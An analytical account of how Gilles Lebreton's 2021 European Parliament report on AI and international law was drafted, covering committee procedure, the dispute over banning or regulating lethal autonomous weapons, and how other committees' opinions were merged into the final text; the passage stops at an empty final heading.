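# How Gilles Lebreton's 2021 European Parliament report on AI and international law was drafted

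## The procedure, the appointment of Lebreton and the other AI reports of 2020

On 20 January 2021 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on artificial intelligence (AI) and international law. It set out Parliament's views on AI in weapons and armies, in public services such as hospitals and courts, and in cross-border legal disputes. The resolution began as a report by Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the right-wing nationalist group Identity and Democracy (ID), in Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI).

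Accounts of the text often confuse three dates. The European Parliament's official procedure file, *Artificial intelligence*, records that the Legal Affairs Committee approved the report on 10 December 2020 and tabled it as document A9-0001/2021 on 4 January 2021, and that the full Parliament adopted it on 20 January by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Some of the confusion probably began when the committee issued a statement on the day of its vote, and coverage such as Janes' *No human out of the loop for autonomous weapons* presented the committee's text as a new report of the European Parliament. A summary on the AI-Regulation website, *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, contains more serious errors. It dates the committee's adoption of the resolution to 20 January 2020, a week before Lebreton was appointed, and treats a text of December 2020 as a separate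 resolution.

### How Parliament makes an own-initiative report

An own-initiative report (INI in Parliament's files) is one that Parliament writes on a subject of its choice. If nobody has referred the subject to a committee, the committee must first get permission from the Conference of Presidents, which consists of Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups. This condition is in Rule 55 of the current rulebook (European Parliament, 2025). Lebreton's file cites Rule 54, which covered own-initiative reports in the rulebook of the 2019 to 2024 term (European Parliament, 2023). New rules took effect in July 2024, and Mańko (2024) explains that Parliament also tried to use them to settle disputes between committees over files more quickly.

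One member, the rapporteur, drafts the text and steers it through committee and plenary. Each of the other groups can name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file for that group and negotiates changes. Lebreton had five shadows:

- Emil Radev, for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP)
- Marcos Ros Sempere, for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D)
- Karen Melchior, for the liberal Renew Europe
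- Sergey Lagodinsky, for the Greens
- Angel Dzhambazki, for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR)

The procedure file has no shadow for the Left group.

Members then table amendments to the draft. The rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs try to merge competing amendments into compromises, the committee votes, and the result goes to the plenary as a motion for a resolution. The rapporteur adds his own explanatory statement, which nobody votes on. A rapporteur therefore has the most influence at the start, over the structure and first wording, and less with each round of voting.

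Other committees can send the committee responsible an opinion, a list of suggested paragraphs that it votes on and can reject. An associated committee has more power because part of the subject falls within its own remit. Under what was then Rule 57, the two committees agree on a timetable and their rapporteurs are supposed to look for a common text. The committee responsible must accept, without a vote, any amendment on a matter that belongs exclusively to the associated committee. If it rejects one of the associated committee's amendments on a shared matter, that committee can submit the amendment directly to the plenary. The Foreign Affairs Committee (AFET) was an associated committee for Lebreton's report, with the Estonian liberal Urmas Paet as its rapporteur. The committees for the internal market, transport and civil liberties sent ordinary opinions, and Constitutional Affairs decided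 not to send one.

### Lebreton's appointment

Lebreton is a professor of public law from the University of Le Havre. He entered Parliament in 2014 for Marine Le Pen's National Front, which became the National Rally in 2018. Parliament announced the referral of the AI file to JURI on 16 January 2020, and the committee appointed him rapporteur on 27 January. Two of the other committees had already named their rapporteurs, Transport on 15 January and Foreign Affairs on 22 January.

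The political groups in a committee divide the reports roughly in proportion to their size. In *The European Parliament after the 2019 Elections*, Ripoll Servent (2019) writes that both posts and reports are distributed under the D'Hondt system, a formula for allocating seats proportionally. The coordinators, who are each group's lead members in the committee, negotiate who gets which report. In most committees, each group starts with a number of points based on its size, and its coordinator uses them to obtain the reports it wants. By late 2019 Lebreton was ID's coordinator in JURI, according to Hansens, a journalist at the Brussels news service Agence Europe. He would normally have taken part in the negotiations over the AI reports.

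Half a year earlier, the same committee had refused to have him as its chair. ID was the fifth-largest group after the 2019 elections, with 73 members, and a provisional share-out in June gave it the chairs of Agriculture and Legal Affairs, according to Agence Europe's *Distribution of parliamentary committees, a cordon sanitaire could be prepared*. ID nominated Lebreton for Legal Affairs, but the committee rejected him on 10 July, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs apply cordon sanitaire against Identity and Democracy political group*. It elected Lucy Nethsingha, a British liberal, although Britain was about to leave the EU. Euronews' *Far right blocked from powerful positions in European Parliament* (2019) reported that the socialist, liberal and green groups had joined forces to keep anti-EU members from heading any committee. Ripoll Servent adds a reason specific to JURI. The committee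 deals with the rule of law and with members' immunity from prosecution, so a far-right chair seemed to contradict its purpose.

A report was easier to obtain than a committee chair. A chair needs the votes of the committee, where a majority can override the proportional share-out, whereas coordinators normally allocate reports without an election. The cordon also did not keep Lebreton away from sensitive files later. *9 Reports of Gilles LEBRETON*, in the parliamentary database Parltrack, lists five reports by him on requests to lift a member's immunity and two on EU design law, which is binding legislation. The AI report is the only one of the nine that did not start from a request or proposal sent to the committee. The procedure file does not explain why this particular subject went to ID.

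### What the title covers

The report's title opens with "questions of interpretation and application of international law" and then narrows the field three times. The wording probably reflects an agreement between committees about which of them would cover what. In May 2020 Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* reported that the division of AI work between committees "has not been easy", with a dozen or so reports in preparation. The procedure numbers are consecutive. The ethics report is 2020/2012, Lebreton's is 2020/2013, civil liability is 2020/2014, intellectual property is 2020/2015 and the report on criminal law is 2020/2016. It looks as if Parliament divided up the whole subject at once.

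The words "in so far as the EU is affected" concern the EU's competence, since defence is mainly the responsibility of the member states. Lebreton addressed this in the explanatory statement to the tabled report, the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021). He wrote that the European Defence Fund already pays for military research projects that use AI, so the EU is directly concerned.

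According to a recital in the tabled report, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had left military uses out of its White Paper on AI. That was a good argument for covering them, but it is unlikely to be why "military uses" are in the title. The Commission published the White Paper on 19 February 2020, a month after JURI received the file. This assumes that the file had its present title from the start, as such files usually do. Parliament had its own reasons by then, and had already passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in September 2018. Lebreton also pointed out that the world's main powers all treat military AI as a priority for their armies.

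"State authority" covers governments' use of AI outside the armed forces. Lebreton said he included this part because several members wanted the report to cover it in a JURI debate on 16 June 2020, and he chose health and justice as the two most sensitive areas. In the same debate, some members asked for private international law, the rules that decide which country's courts and laws apply to a dispute. The report's title does not mention this subject, and Lebreton treated it briefly, citing Parliament's limits on length.

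The report excludes criminal justice because the Civil Liberties Committee was writing a separate report on AI in criminal law. The title presents this exclusion as a limit on the subject, but recital H of the tabled report presents it as a fact, stating in effect that questions of state authority over these technologies lie outside the scope of criminal justice. Taken literally this is wrong, since police forces and criminal courts are clear examples of state authority. The drafters seem to have turned the title into a sentence without noticing that its meaning had changed.

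### The three reports that went first

JURI was working on three other AI reports in 2020, and all of them overtook Lebreton's. The committee votes in the table are from Parliament's press release, *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*. The October plenary votes are from its official 2020 summaries, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* and *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies*. The figures are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

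| Subject | Rapporteur | Type | Committee vote | Plenary vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Ibán García del Blanco (S&D, Spain) | Legislative initiative | 1 October 2020: 20, 0, 4 | 20 October 2020: 559, 44, 88 |
| Civil liability | Axel Voss (EPP, Germany) | Legislative initiative | 1 October 2020: 23, 0, 1 | 20 October 2020: 626, 25, 40 |
| Intellectual property | Stéphane Séjourné (Renew, France) | Own initiative | 1 October 2020: 19, 3, 2 | 20 October 2020: 612, 66, 12 |
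| International law | Gilles Lebreton (ID, France) | Own initiative | 10 December 2020 | 20 January 2021: 364, 274, 52 |

García del Blanco asked the Commission for a regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state, on the ethical principles for developing and using AI. National authorities would assess high-risk systems and issue a European certificate of ethical compliance. The draft had also provided for a new EU agency for AI, but when JURI discussed the draft on 12 May 2020, most groups, including ID, questioned the need for one. The tabled text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), gives the coordinating role to the Commission "and/or" any EU bodies it might designate.

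Voss dealt with who pays when an AI system causes damage. The full text of the resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), proposed making operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove fault. An annex would list all high-risk systems, and the Commission would review it at least every six months. Voss compared the operator to the owner of a car, who controls a risk to others and has to insure against it. Producers would stay under the existing directive on defective products, which the Commission was to update.

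Séjourné's report made more modest requests. It criticised the Commission for not addressing intellectual property in its plans for AI, and mainly called for an impact assessment. The committee also held that AI should not have legal personality and that only humans can be inventors.

Petitjean pointed out in *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence* that only the reports by García del Blanco and Voss were legislative. A legislative-initiative report (INL) is an own-initiative report that formally asks the Commission to propose a law, usually with a draft attached, because Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself. Rule 47 as it then stood, which the European Parliament's constitutional committee reprinted when it revised the rules, required such reports to win a majority of all members, not just of those voting. With 705 seats at the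 time, that meant 353 votes. Lebreton's report did not need this majority, though its 364 votes would have narrowly reached it.

Requests that meet the higher bar place a firmer duty on the Commission to respond. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission must give its reasons if it declines to make the proposal. In a 2010 framework agreement, it also undertook to report on its follow-up within three months, and either to present a proposal within a year or to include one in its next annual work programme. Ursula von der Leyen went further before she took office as Commission president in 2019, promising to answer such requests with a legislative act. The Commission has to answer an ordinary own-initiative report only with a written account of what it has done about Parliament's specific requests, due within three months under the same agreement.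 Its reply to Lebreton's report is dated 9 July 2021, nearly six months after the vote. The Commission had proposed its AI Act that April, leaving out systems for exclusively military purposes.

Lebreton's report could not oblige the Commission to legislate. Its subject is enough to explain this, since the EU has little power to legislate on warfare. The larger groups need not have given ID the file for that reason, because Séjourné's report was of the same type and his group, Renew, was one of those behind the cordon.

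### Why Lebreton's report came three months later

The delay began in the spring. Voss's draft, the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (2020), is dated 4 May. JURI first discussed the ethics, liability and intellectual property drafts on 12 May. Lebreton had only a working document at that stage, a preliminary paper without a draft resolution, and the committee postponed its discussion to 16 June. His draft report followed on 14 July.

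That put him 71 days behind Voss. The committee voted on his report 70 days after the other three, so the delay did not grow between draft and vote, even though the Civil Liberties Committee delivered its opinion only on 23 November. The timing of that opinion would have made an October vote difficult in any case, but the late start accounts for the whole gap. The Christmas break then lengthened it from ten weeks to three months.

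### Defence in the ethics resolution

By the time Lebreton's report reached the plenary, Parliament had already said a lot about military AI. The ethics report as tabled has a fifteen-paragraph chapter on security and defence and returns to the subject later. In it, JURI called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems that can strike without meaningful human control. It wanted humans to be entirely responsible for decisions to use AI weapons, and it wanted military systems to have a "black box" that records every data transaction. It also asked for more investment in European military AI so that the EU would not fall behind. It regretted that the White Paper had ignored military aspects, a gap also noted in the recital in Lebreton's report, and requested a separate AI strategy for defence.

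The two reports overlap because the Foreign Affairs Committee was an associated committee on both files, and Paet was its rapporteur on both. The chapter in the ethics report opens with a paragraph on the values behind EU defence policy that reappears, slightly expanded, as paragraph 2 of Lebreton's. Committee members working on defence in the ethics file were already arguing in May 2020 over how much human control to demand. Parltrack's *9 Amendments of Christophe GRUDLER related to 2020/2012(INL)* includes one in which Grudler, a French liberal, proposed replacing "human-in-the-loop", where a person has to approve an action, with the looser "human-on-the-loop", where a person supervises and can step in. The tabled ethics report has both terms, along with "human-in-command".

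On weapons, Lebreton's report mostly dealt with matters that Parliament had addressed three months before. Its additions were largely legal. Citing a 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, JURI held that the novelty of a weapon cannot excuse a departure from humanitarian law. It applied the same conditions to AI in irregular warfare as in conventional war, and it wanted the EU's foreign policy chief to open the way to worldwide negotiations on arms control for AI weapons. The report also repeated the call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but, unlike the ethics report, set conditions under which their use might be lawful.

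## Lebreton's working document and first draft, April to July 2020

Those conditions go back to Lebreton's working document of 29 April 2020. In it, according to Agence Europe, he complained that the Commission's work on AI left out the military side. Parliament had voted in 2018 for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), but Lebreton considered such a treaty unlikely, given the positions of the major military powers. He argued that Parliament could better influence the United Nations group of governmental experts already discussing these weapons by offering "constructive proposals to regulate the use of these systems".

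### Rules or a ban

Parliament adopted its resolution on autonomous weapons on 12 September 2018. According to the tabled version of Lebreton's report, the resolution called for a common EU position against developing, producing or using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that can strike without meaningful human control, and for negotiations to begin on an international prohibition. It defined LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets, and held that every attack must involve significant human intervention. Parliament had also called for a ban in 2014, according to a Foreign Affairs Committee amendment reproduced by Parltrack. Lebreton was therefore asking his colleagues to move away from a settled position.

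His forecast was reasonable, because the UN group decides by consensus and one country can therefore block a ban. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Members of the Foreign Affairs Committee saw the same obstacle. One of their amendments named Russia and the United States as the main developers of LAWS, and another stated that countries have an inherent interest in the fastest and most effective offensive weapons, regardless of the law.

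He has also been right so far. In a report on autonomous weapons from its current term, France's Assemblée nationale warned of growing risks from the lack of a binding international framework. In the 2025–26 session, its deputies were still discussing how Europe could take a common position on the subject. Morocco wrote to the UN in 2025 that countries were debating whether to regulate or prohibit such weapons.

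But Lebreton's argument does not show that Parliament should have dropped the ban. A country that can block a ban can also block binding rules on use, and no such rules exist today either. Presumably he expected the major powers to accept milder terms, although terms mild enough for all of them might not restrain anyone much. His argument also did not address the 2018 resolution's other demand, a common EU position, which needed the agreement of the member states but not of the United States or Russia.

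Supporters of a ban could cite precedents, and an amendment in the Civil Liberties Committee noted that the world had already outlawed chemical and biological weapons as entire categories. The comparison is imperfect because Russia and the United States joined both conventions. A ban on LAWS would probably look more like the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which most countries joined but Russia, the United States and China did not. Such a treaty can put pressure on major powers that stay out, but it does not bind them.

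Another amendment in the same committee called for an immediate ban on all autonomous weapons, including those that are only partly autonomous, on the grounds that meaningful human oversight is hard to define and monitor in war and that the technology would outpace the rules during years of negotiation over definitions. The difficulty of defining oversight is a serious problem for any rules based on human control. It affects Lebreton's approach and the 2018 resolution equally, since the resolution objected to weapons without meaningful human control and so needed the same definition. A ban on all autonomous weapons would also require countries to agree on what autonomy is.

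Overall, Lebreton was probably right about the treaty. He had a weaker case for thinking that Parliament would gain influence by asking for less.

### What the debate of 16 June changed

The Legal Affairs Committee discussed the working document on 16 June, after a postponement, and members asked for what became the parts on state authority and private international law. Lebreton does not name these members in his explanatory statement or mention any objection to his position on autonomous weapons.

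The additions took up 11 of the draft's 27 paragraphs, and Lebreton produced the draft exactly four weeks after the debate. State authority was already in the report's title, so the members who asked for it were not really widening the subject. Lebreton had begun with a narrower report than Parliament had authorised. He later adopted the addition as his own. *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes his January 2021 description of the report as covering "three areas of state sovereignty: military, justice, and health", which leaves out private international law.

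### Reconstructing the July draft

The draft (PE653.860v01-00) dates from 14 July 2020. Its contents can be reconstructed from the 135 amendments to it, which the European Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2020) dates to 15 September. The last amendment would have added a paragraph 27a, so the draft had 27 paragraphs, probably followed by the usual instruction to forward the resolution to the other institutions.

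Amendments usually include the text they would change. Marcos Ros Sempere, the shadow rapporteur for the Socialists and Democrats, sought to change or delete 22 of the 27 paragraphs. Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Marcos ROS SEMPERE related to 2020/2013(INI)* gives Lebreton's full wording for paragraphs Ros Sempere wanted to delete, but runs old and new words together for those he wanted to edit. Parltrack's *15 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2013(INI)* can be used to check eight paragraphs. Nobody amended paragraphs 5, 12 and 13, so their content is inferred from the tabled report.

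| Paragraphs | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Definition of AI |
| 2–7 | Principles for all military AI |
| 8–13 | Special rules for LAWS |
| 14–15 | European Defence Fund |
| 16–23 | State authority: health and justice |
| 24–26 | Private international law |
| 27 | Closing principle |

### Principles for all military AI

Lebreton defined AI as a set of methods that let technical systems perceive their surroundings, solve problems independently, make decisions, act and learn from the results. He required that a human be able to correct or halt any military system using AI at any time, and to disable it if it behaves unexpectedly. He also required that the system's decision-making be traceable, so that investigators can identify the person responsible.

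Military AI also had to comply with humanitarian law, in particular the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians. Paragraph 5 was probably the paragraph that now refers to the 1998 Rome Statute and its prohibition of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Under the principle of proportionality, an attack is lawful only if the means are in balance with the objective. Lebreton wanted a human to make that assessment or expressly approve it. The words "expressly approved" allowed a machine to make the assessment if a commander approved it.

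In paragraph 7, Lebreton applied these requirements to logistics, information processing, defensive systems, "collaborative combat" and real-time decision support, as well as to weapons. Even a supply-planning program would therefore have needed a human able to halt it.

### Special rules for autonomous weapons

In paragraph 8, Lebreton described LAWS as weapons that can identify a target and decide to attack it without human intervention. His description is based on what the machine can do, whereas Parliament's 2018 definition is based on whether a human controls it.

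A drone that picks out and attacks vehicles by itself while an operator watches and can take over would count as a LAWS under Lebreton's definition. It could still be lawful, because paragraph 9 required only control strict enough "to enable a human to take over command at any time". Under the 2018 resolution, it would be lawful only if watching counted as meaningful control over the choice of each target. Watching probably would not count, since Parliament wanted significant human intervention in every attack. Lebreton's standard was close to the "human-on-the-loop" that Grudler proposed in the ethics file.

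Lebreton wanted to ban systems without any human control, which he called "human out of the loop". The working document had therefore made the choice look starker than it was. He and the 2018 Parliament would both have prohibited some autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about those that attack on their own under supervision.

The draft also said that countries should use LAWS only in clearly defined cases, under authorisation procedures they had set in advance. The public, or at least the national parliament, should have access to those procedures, whether or not the country belonged to NATO. This was one of Lebreton's better ideas, because a parliament can check a written procedure much more easily than what happened in a battle. The weapons also had to comply with the CCW, including its prohibition of "excessively injurious" weapons.

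Paragraphs 12 and 13 almost certainly became paragraphs 39 and 40 of the tabled report, which directly follow the ones on authorisation and the CCW. In paragraph 39, the committee suggests adding LAWS to the weapons covered by the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, to prevent their uncontrolled spread. In paragraph 40, it calls for a ban on LAWS that look human, so that nobody mistakes a robot for a person. The trade proposal has the same difficulty Lebreton saw in a ban, because it needs international agreement and Russia has never joined the treaty. Most of these conditions remained in the adopted resolution, alongside renewed calls for a ban.

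### The European Defence Fund

Lebreton wrote that the fund exists to finance innovative military research projects, especially on AI, "even when they concern LAWS". He suggested that the fund remind companies and governments that its money did not relieve them of the responsibility to make sure future military uses of the AI complied with paragraphs 2 to 13.

This is the hardest passage in the draft to defend. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already agreed that the fund would exclude lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets. A member of the Foreign Affairs Committee had cited the agreement in an amendment to that committee's opinion, which dates from 7 July, a week before Lebreton's draft. His definition of LAWS was wider, so some of the weapons he had in mind might still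 have qualified for money. He should still have mentioned the exclusion, and a reminder to companies was a weak substitute.

### State authority and private international law

The part on state authority opened with Lebreton's warning about powerful private groups that own advanced AI. He wanted member states to prevent them from challenging or even usurping the state's authority. The English version left out "not", so it read as a call for governments to ensure that private ownership "does result in the authority of the state being challenged". Ros Sempere and Vázquez Lázara each tabled an amendment to insert the missing word, and Ros Sempere tabled another to delete the whole paragraph.

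Other paragraphs covered public services. Anyone dealing with an AI system there should know that they could ask for a human professional instead, and should get one without undue delay. If an authority based a decision solely or largely on an AI system's output, it should tell the person affected.

Lebreton listed uses of AI in health, from robot-assisted surgery to software for responding to epidemics. He asked for protection of patients' data, equal access to treatment and respect for the Hippocratic Oath. He was more enthusiastic about AI in the courts, writing that it enables judges to reach decisions faster and makes those decisions "more rational and more in keeping with the law in force". He offered no evidence for this. But he insisted on the right of access to a judge, and on every judge's right to depart from the solution AI suggests. He did not state outright in any of the eight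 paragraphs that a human must make the final decision in court.

The three paragraphs on private international law began with the hope that AI could help with the growing number of cross-border disputes. Lebreton saw a risk that biased programming could lead a tool that helps decide which law applies to systematically favour one country's laws over another's. The draft's other warnings about discrimination were more general. He also wanted European rules for cross-border damage involving self-driving vehicles, which he expected to cause particularly many disputes.

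### The closing principle and Heidegger

Paragraph 27 described AI as a scientific advance that must not undermine the law and must always be governed by it. Lebreton added that the drafting of the report had been guided by the principle that the power of algorithms must never lead to breaches of democracy or the rule of law.

Lebreton develops the point in the explanatory statement, which the European Parliament published with the tabled report. Much of the statement probably dates from July, since it still has the list of military uses from draft paragraph 7, which the committee had dropped from the resolution. Its heading "guiding principle" is also singular, whereas the tabled resolution has several guiding principles. Lebreton cites the 2018 resolution in the statement only as evidence that LAWS are especially dangerous, and leaves out its call for a ban, which he had acknowledged in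 the working document.

The statement ends with a quotation from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who warned that we are most at the mercy of technology when we regard it as neutral. Lebreton uses it to argue that AI can endanger democratic principles and the rule of law, and that we must be clear-sighted in facing those dangers. The quotation suits paragraph 27 but fits awkwardly with the rules on weapons. Lebreton's case for allowing some autonomous weapons depends on a human being able to control them, but in the lecture the quotation comes from, Heidegger doubted that people could master technology by treating it as a tool.

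## What the Foreign Affairs committee and three other committees added

Lebreton's draft had 27 paragraphs. The text that the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) tabled in January 2021 had 95, not counting the instruction to forward it to the other institutions. Much of the difference came from four other committees, whose opinions appear after the resolution in the tabled report. More than half of the 95 paragraphs contain wording from at least one of these opinions.

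Foreign Affairs and Internal Market voted on their opinions a week before the date of Lebreton's draft, and Transport voted on the day it was dated. These three committees had at most his working document to respond to, so they wrote free-standing paragraphs on whatever they thought the report should cover. Civil Liberties voted in November, two months after JURI's members had tabled their amendments. Constitutional Affairs declined to give an opinion.

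| Committee | Rapporteur | Vote in 2020 (for, against, abstaining) | Paragraphs | Share that JURI reused almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | Urmas Paet (Renew, Estonia) | 6 July: 60, 6, 4 | 18 | About half |
| Internal Market | Andreas Schwab (EPP, Germany) | 7 July: 39, 1, 4 | 9 | A third |
| Transport | Ondřej Kovařík (Renew, Czechia) | 14 July: 36, 8, 5 | 18 | Over a third |
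| Civil Liberties | Patryk Jaki (ECR, Poland) | 17 November: 56, 4, 0 | 25 | Nearly three quarters |

The shares are approximate, because JURI shortened and merged many paragraphs.

Lebreton's own group, ID, gave the July opinions little support. Of the 16 ID members who took part in those three votes, two voted in favour, one voted against and 13 abstained. But all six ID members in the Civil Liberties committee voted for the November opinion. The roll calls don't record why. One possible reason is that a colleague's report was at stake by November. Another is that Jaki's group was closer to ID politically than Paet's or Schwab's.

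### Foreign Affairs and its special status

Paet's opinion mainly concerned human responsibility for what weapons do. It required human operators to take every decision to use lethal force with highly autonomous weapons, and it held states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible for the results. JURI made the rule on operators stricter in paragraph 27 of its text, which covers weapons with "a certain level" of autonomy rather than a high level and extends the rule to the selection of targets. Lebreton's draft would have allowed a weapon to pick its own targets while an operator watched, but JURI's text would not.

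The opinion also fixed the draft's weakest passage, which covered the European Defence Fund. Lebreton had left out an exclusion that Foreign Affairs welcomed in paragraph 13 of its opinion, and JURI added that welcome to paragraph 41.

Some of the proposals began with individual members. Parltrack reproduces many of the 67 amendments to Paet's draft opinion. One called on the EU's foreign policy chief to "pave the way for global negotiations" on arms control for AI. It became paragraph 5 of the opinion and then, almost unchanged, paragraph 20 of JURI's text. Another, which ended up in paragraph 19, welcomed a UN expert group on how states should behave in cyberspace. That group is separate from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which JURI supports in paragraph 49.

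JURI changed other paragraphs more. In paragraph 10, Foreign Affairs had set minimum requirements for any military system using AI:

- It must be able to tell combatants from non-combatants and military targets from civilian ones.
- It must recognise when a combatant is surrendering or can no longer fight.
- It must not have indiscriminate effects, cause unnecessary suffering or subject people to cruel or degrading treatment.
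- It must direct force at individuals and not target a category of people.
- It must not be biased or trained on biased data.

JURI's version, in paragraph 30, leaves out the rule against targeting categories of people. This is a serious loss, because a system that treats every man of military age as a target would clearly break that rule. JURI also replaced "biased data" with deliberately incomplete data. Most bias in data is unintentional, so the new wording misses most of the problem. The French version lists combatants twice among the groups the system has to tell apart, which looks like an editing error.

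The cutting did more damage to paragraph 7 of JURI's text. In paragraph 3 of its opinion, Foreign Affairs had asked researchers to build "this principle" into all military AI. It meant the Martens clause, an 1899 rule that people in war remain protected by the principles of humanity and the public conscience even where no treaty applies. JURI moved the clause to paragraph 15 but left the request to researchers in paragraph 7. There the request follows a paragraph about the EU's security, so readers cannot tell what "this principle" refers to.

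The next part of JURI's paragraph 7 has a worse problem, because it omits a correction that Paet's committee made to his draft opinion. The draft held that no authority could depart from the principles "or certify an AI-enabled system", which taken literally ruled out certifying any such system. The committee limited this to systems that violate the principles. Without that limit, the literal wording of paragraph 7 conflicts with JURI's paragraph 14, which calls for rigorous certification. Perhaps someone in JURI was working from the earlier version, or cut the words to save space.

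These changes also give some idea of how much influence Foreign Affairs had as an associated committee under Rule 57. JURI freely cut and rewrote the military paragraphs, so the two committees seem to have treated the subject as shared. Foreign Affairs cannot have made much use of its right to take rejected amendments to the plenary, because Parltrack lists only one amendment among the plenary votes.

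Associated status put Paet's name on the title page beside Lebreton's, and JURI used something from nearly every paragraph of the Foreign Affairs opinion. But JURI reused a larger share of the text from Civil Liberties, which did not have that status. In the ethics report, the European Parliament had listed all four committees as associated.

### Internal Market: professions, machines and the courts

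The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection* (2020) was the shortest of the four. Schwab's committee wanted human control over all AI and a risk assessment before governments automate work such as the administration of justice. It also asked for investment in skills so that people in regulated professions could adapt.

The opinion opens by deriving human responsibility for risky decisions from Directive 2018/958, a shaky legal basis because that directive is not about AI. It requires governments to test whether new rules for regulated professions are proportionate. Parltrack's *Activities of David CORMAND related to 2020/2013(INI)* includes an amendment by Cormand, a French Green, proposing that humans should also "remain in control of" decisions and actions that could harm individuals or society. The committee kept the narrower sentence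 on responsibility and added a general demand for human control after it.

Paragraph 3 of the opinion was more useful. It raises the question of whether, and how far, a state can act with the help of partly autonomous AI without breaching international obligations such as the right to a fair trial. This is close to the question in the title of Lebreton's report, and no other opinion put it so directly. JURI kept the question in paragraph 23 but did not answer it.

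JURI also copied a paragraph stating that robots that count as machines should meet the safety standards of the EU's Machinery Directive. It placed this in the part on military uses, as paragraph 44. The directive excludes weapons and machines specially built for military purposes, so the paragraph applies to very little there.

### Transport gets a part of its own

Paragraphs 77 to 87 of JURI's text form a separate part on transport. All eleven come, in the same order, from the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2020). In July, Lebreton had used the same number of paragraphs to cover both state authority and private international law. He does not mention transport in his explanatory statement.

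Much of the part has little to do with international law. JURI recalls the advantages of the European rail traffic management system, welcomes research on air traffic control, and notes that intelligent transport systems can reduce congestion. Kovařík's committee had made one proposal that suited the report much better, for a clear international legal framework on who counts as the driver of an autonomous vehicle and who is liable, under the UN conventions on road traffic. JURI left this out of paragraph 81 but kept the sentence on the vehicles' potential to improve mobility, safety and the environment.

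The last three paragraphs of the transport part return to defence. Paragraph 87 covers moving troops and ammunition, and AI weapons mounted on land, sea and air platforms. According to the paragraph, AI in transport could allow new tactics, such as combining drones, unmanned boats and unmanned tanks in an "independent and coordinated" operation. JURI had called for an EU-wide strategy against lethal autonomous weapons in paragraph 29, and it did not explain how paragraph 87 fits with that call.

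The military content may be why Transport was the most divided of the four committees. Five Greens and three members of the Left voted against its opinion. But the tabled report does not record their reasons, and Greens in the other three committees voted in favour.

### Civil Liberties arrives late

The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs* (2020) is dated 23 November. JURI voted on 10 December, about three weeks after Jaki's committee adopted the opinion. JURI's members could no longer table ordinary amendments, but they could still vote on the opinion's paragraphs or work them into compromises. They accepted most of the paragraphs nearly unchanged, probably because copying them was easier than negotiating new ones in the little time left.

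The clearest case is facial recognition, where paragraph 15 of the opinion became paragraph 56 of JURI's text without a change of substance. It is more cautious than a call for a moratorium, since the Commission should first assess what a moratorium would mean and then, depending on the result, consider one. The moratorium would cover use by public authorities in public spaces, schools and healthcare buildings, and by police in semi-public places such as airports. It would last until the results were free of bias and discrimination, there were strict safeguards against misuse, and the technical standards were "fully fundamental rights-compliant", in the words of the official summary that Parltrack reproduces.

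Jaki's committee took a firmer line on social scoring, in which authorities rate citizens on their behaviour. It wanted an explicit ban on large-scale scoring that public authorities use to restrict people's rights. It also wanted the makers of deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, videos or recordings) to label them as not original. JURI adopted both demands, in paragraphs 72 and 76, and added to paragraph 72 a request for human supervision of AI in international child abduction cases.

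These additions became some of the best-known parts of the report. The European Parliament's press release on the plenary vote, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, has three headline points. The third is about social scoring and deepfakes, neither of which Lebreton's draft had mentioned.

The opinion also brought in criminal justice, which the report's title excludes. In paragraph 70, JURI recalls the importance of transparency, impartiality and fairness when AI is used in criminal justice. Paragraph 66 concerns the fight against crime and cybercrime, and the paragraph on facial recognition covers the police. The Civil Liberties committee had little need to raise the subject here, since it had its own report on AI in criminal law. In *EP Input on AI*, Wahl (2021) rightly wrote on the criminal law site eucrim that the resolution did not focus on criminal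 justice but had a number of statements on justice in general and on facial recognition.

### What JURI left out

JURI dropped two of the boldest proposals from Foreign Affairs. The first was a European agency for AI, which would have worked on common standards and certification and cooperated with NATO on military uses. In May, most groups in JURI had already doubted the need for such an agency.

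The second was a call for developers of lethal autonomous weapons to stop all design, prototyping and production. A member's amendment had addressed the call only to Russia and the United States. Foreign Affairs extended it to all developers, which would have included European companies. The call was hard to reconcile with Lebreton's conditions for using such weapons, since they could not be used lawfully if nobody was allowed to build them. JURI kept the conditions and left out the call, which was meant to slow the arms race. It also kept the opinion's observation that this race is moving faster than the law.

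JURI's smaller omissions include the Internal Market committee's proposals for market surveillance of AI products and for open data in public services. JURI also left out the Civil Liberties committee's request that the Commission provide clear criteria for determining how risky AI is in different fields. This was probably the most practical of the omitted suggestions. The AI Act that the Commission proposed the following April was built around levels of risk.

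### Repetitions and misplaced paragraphs

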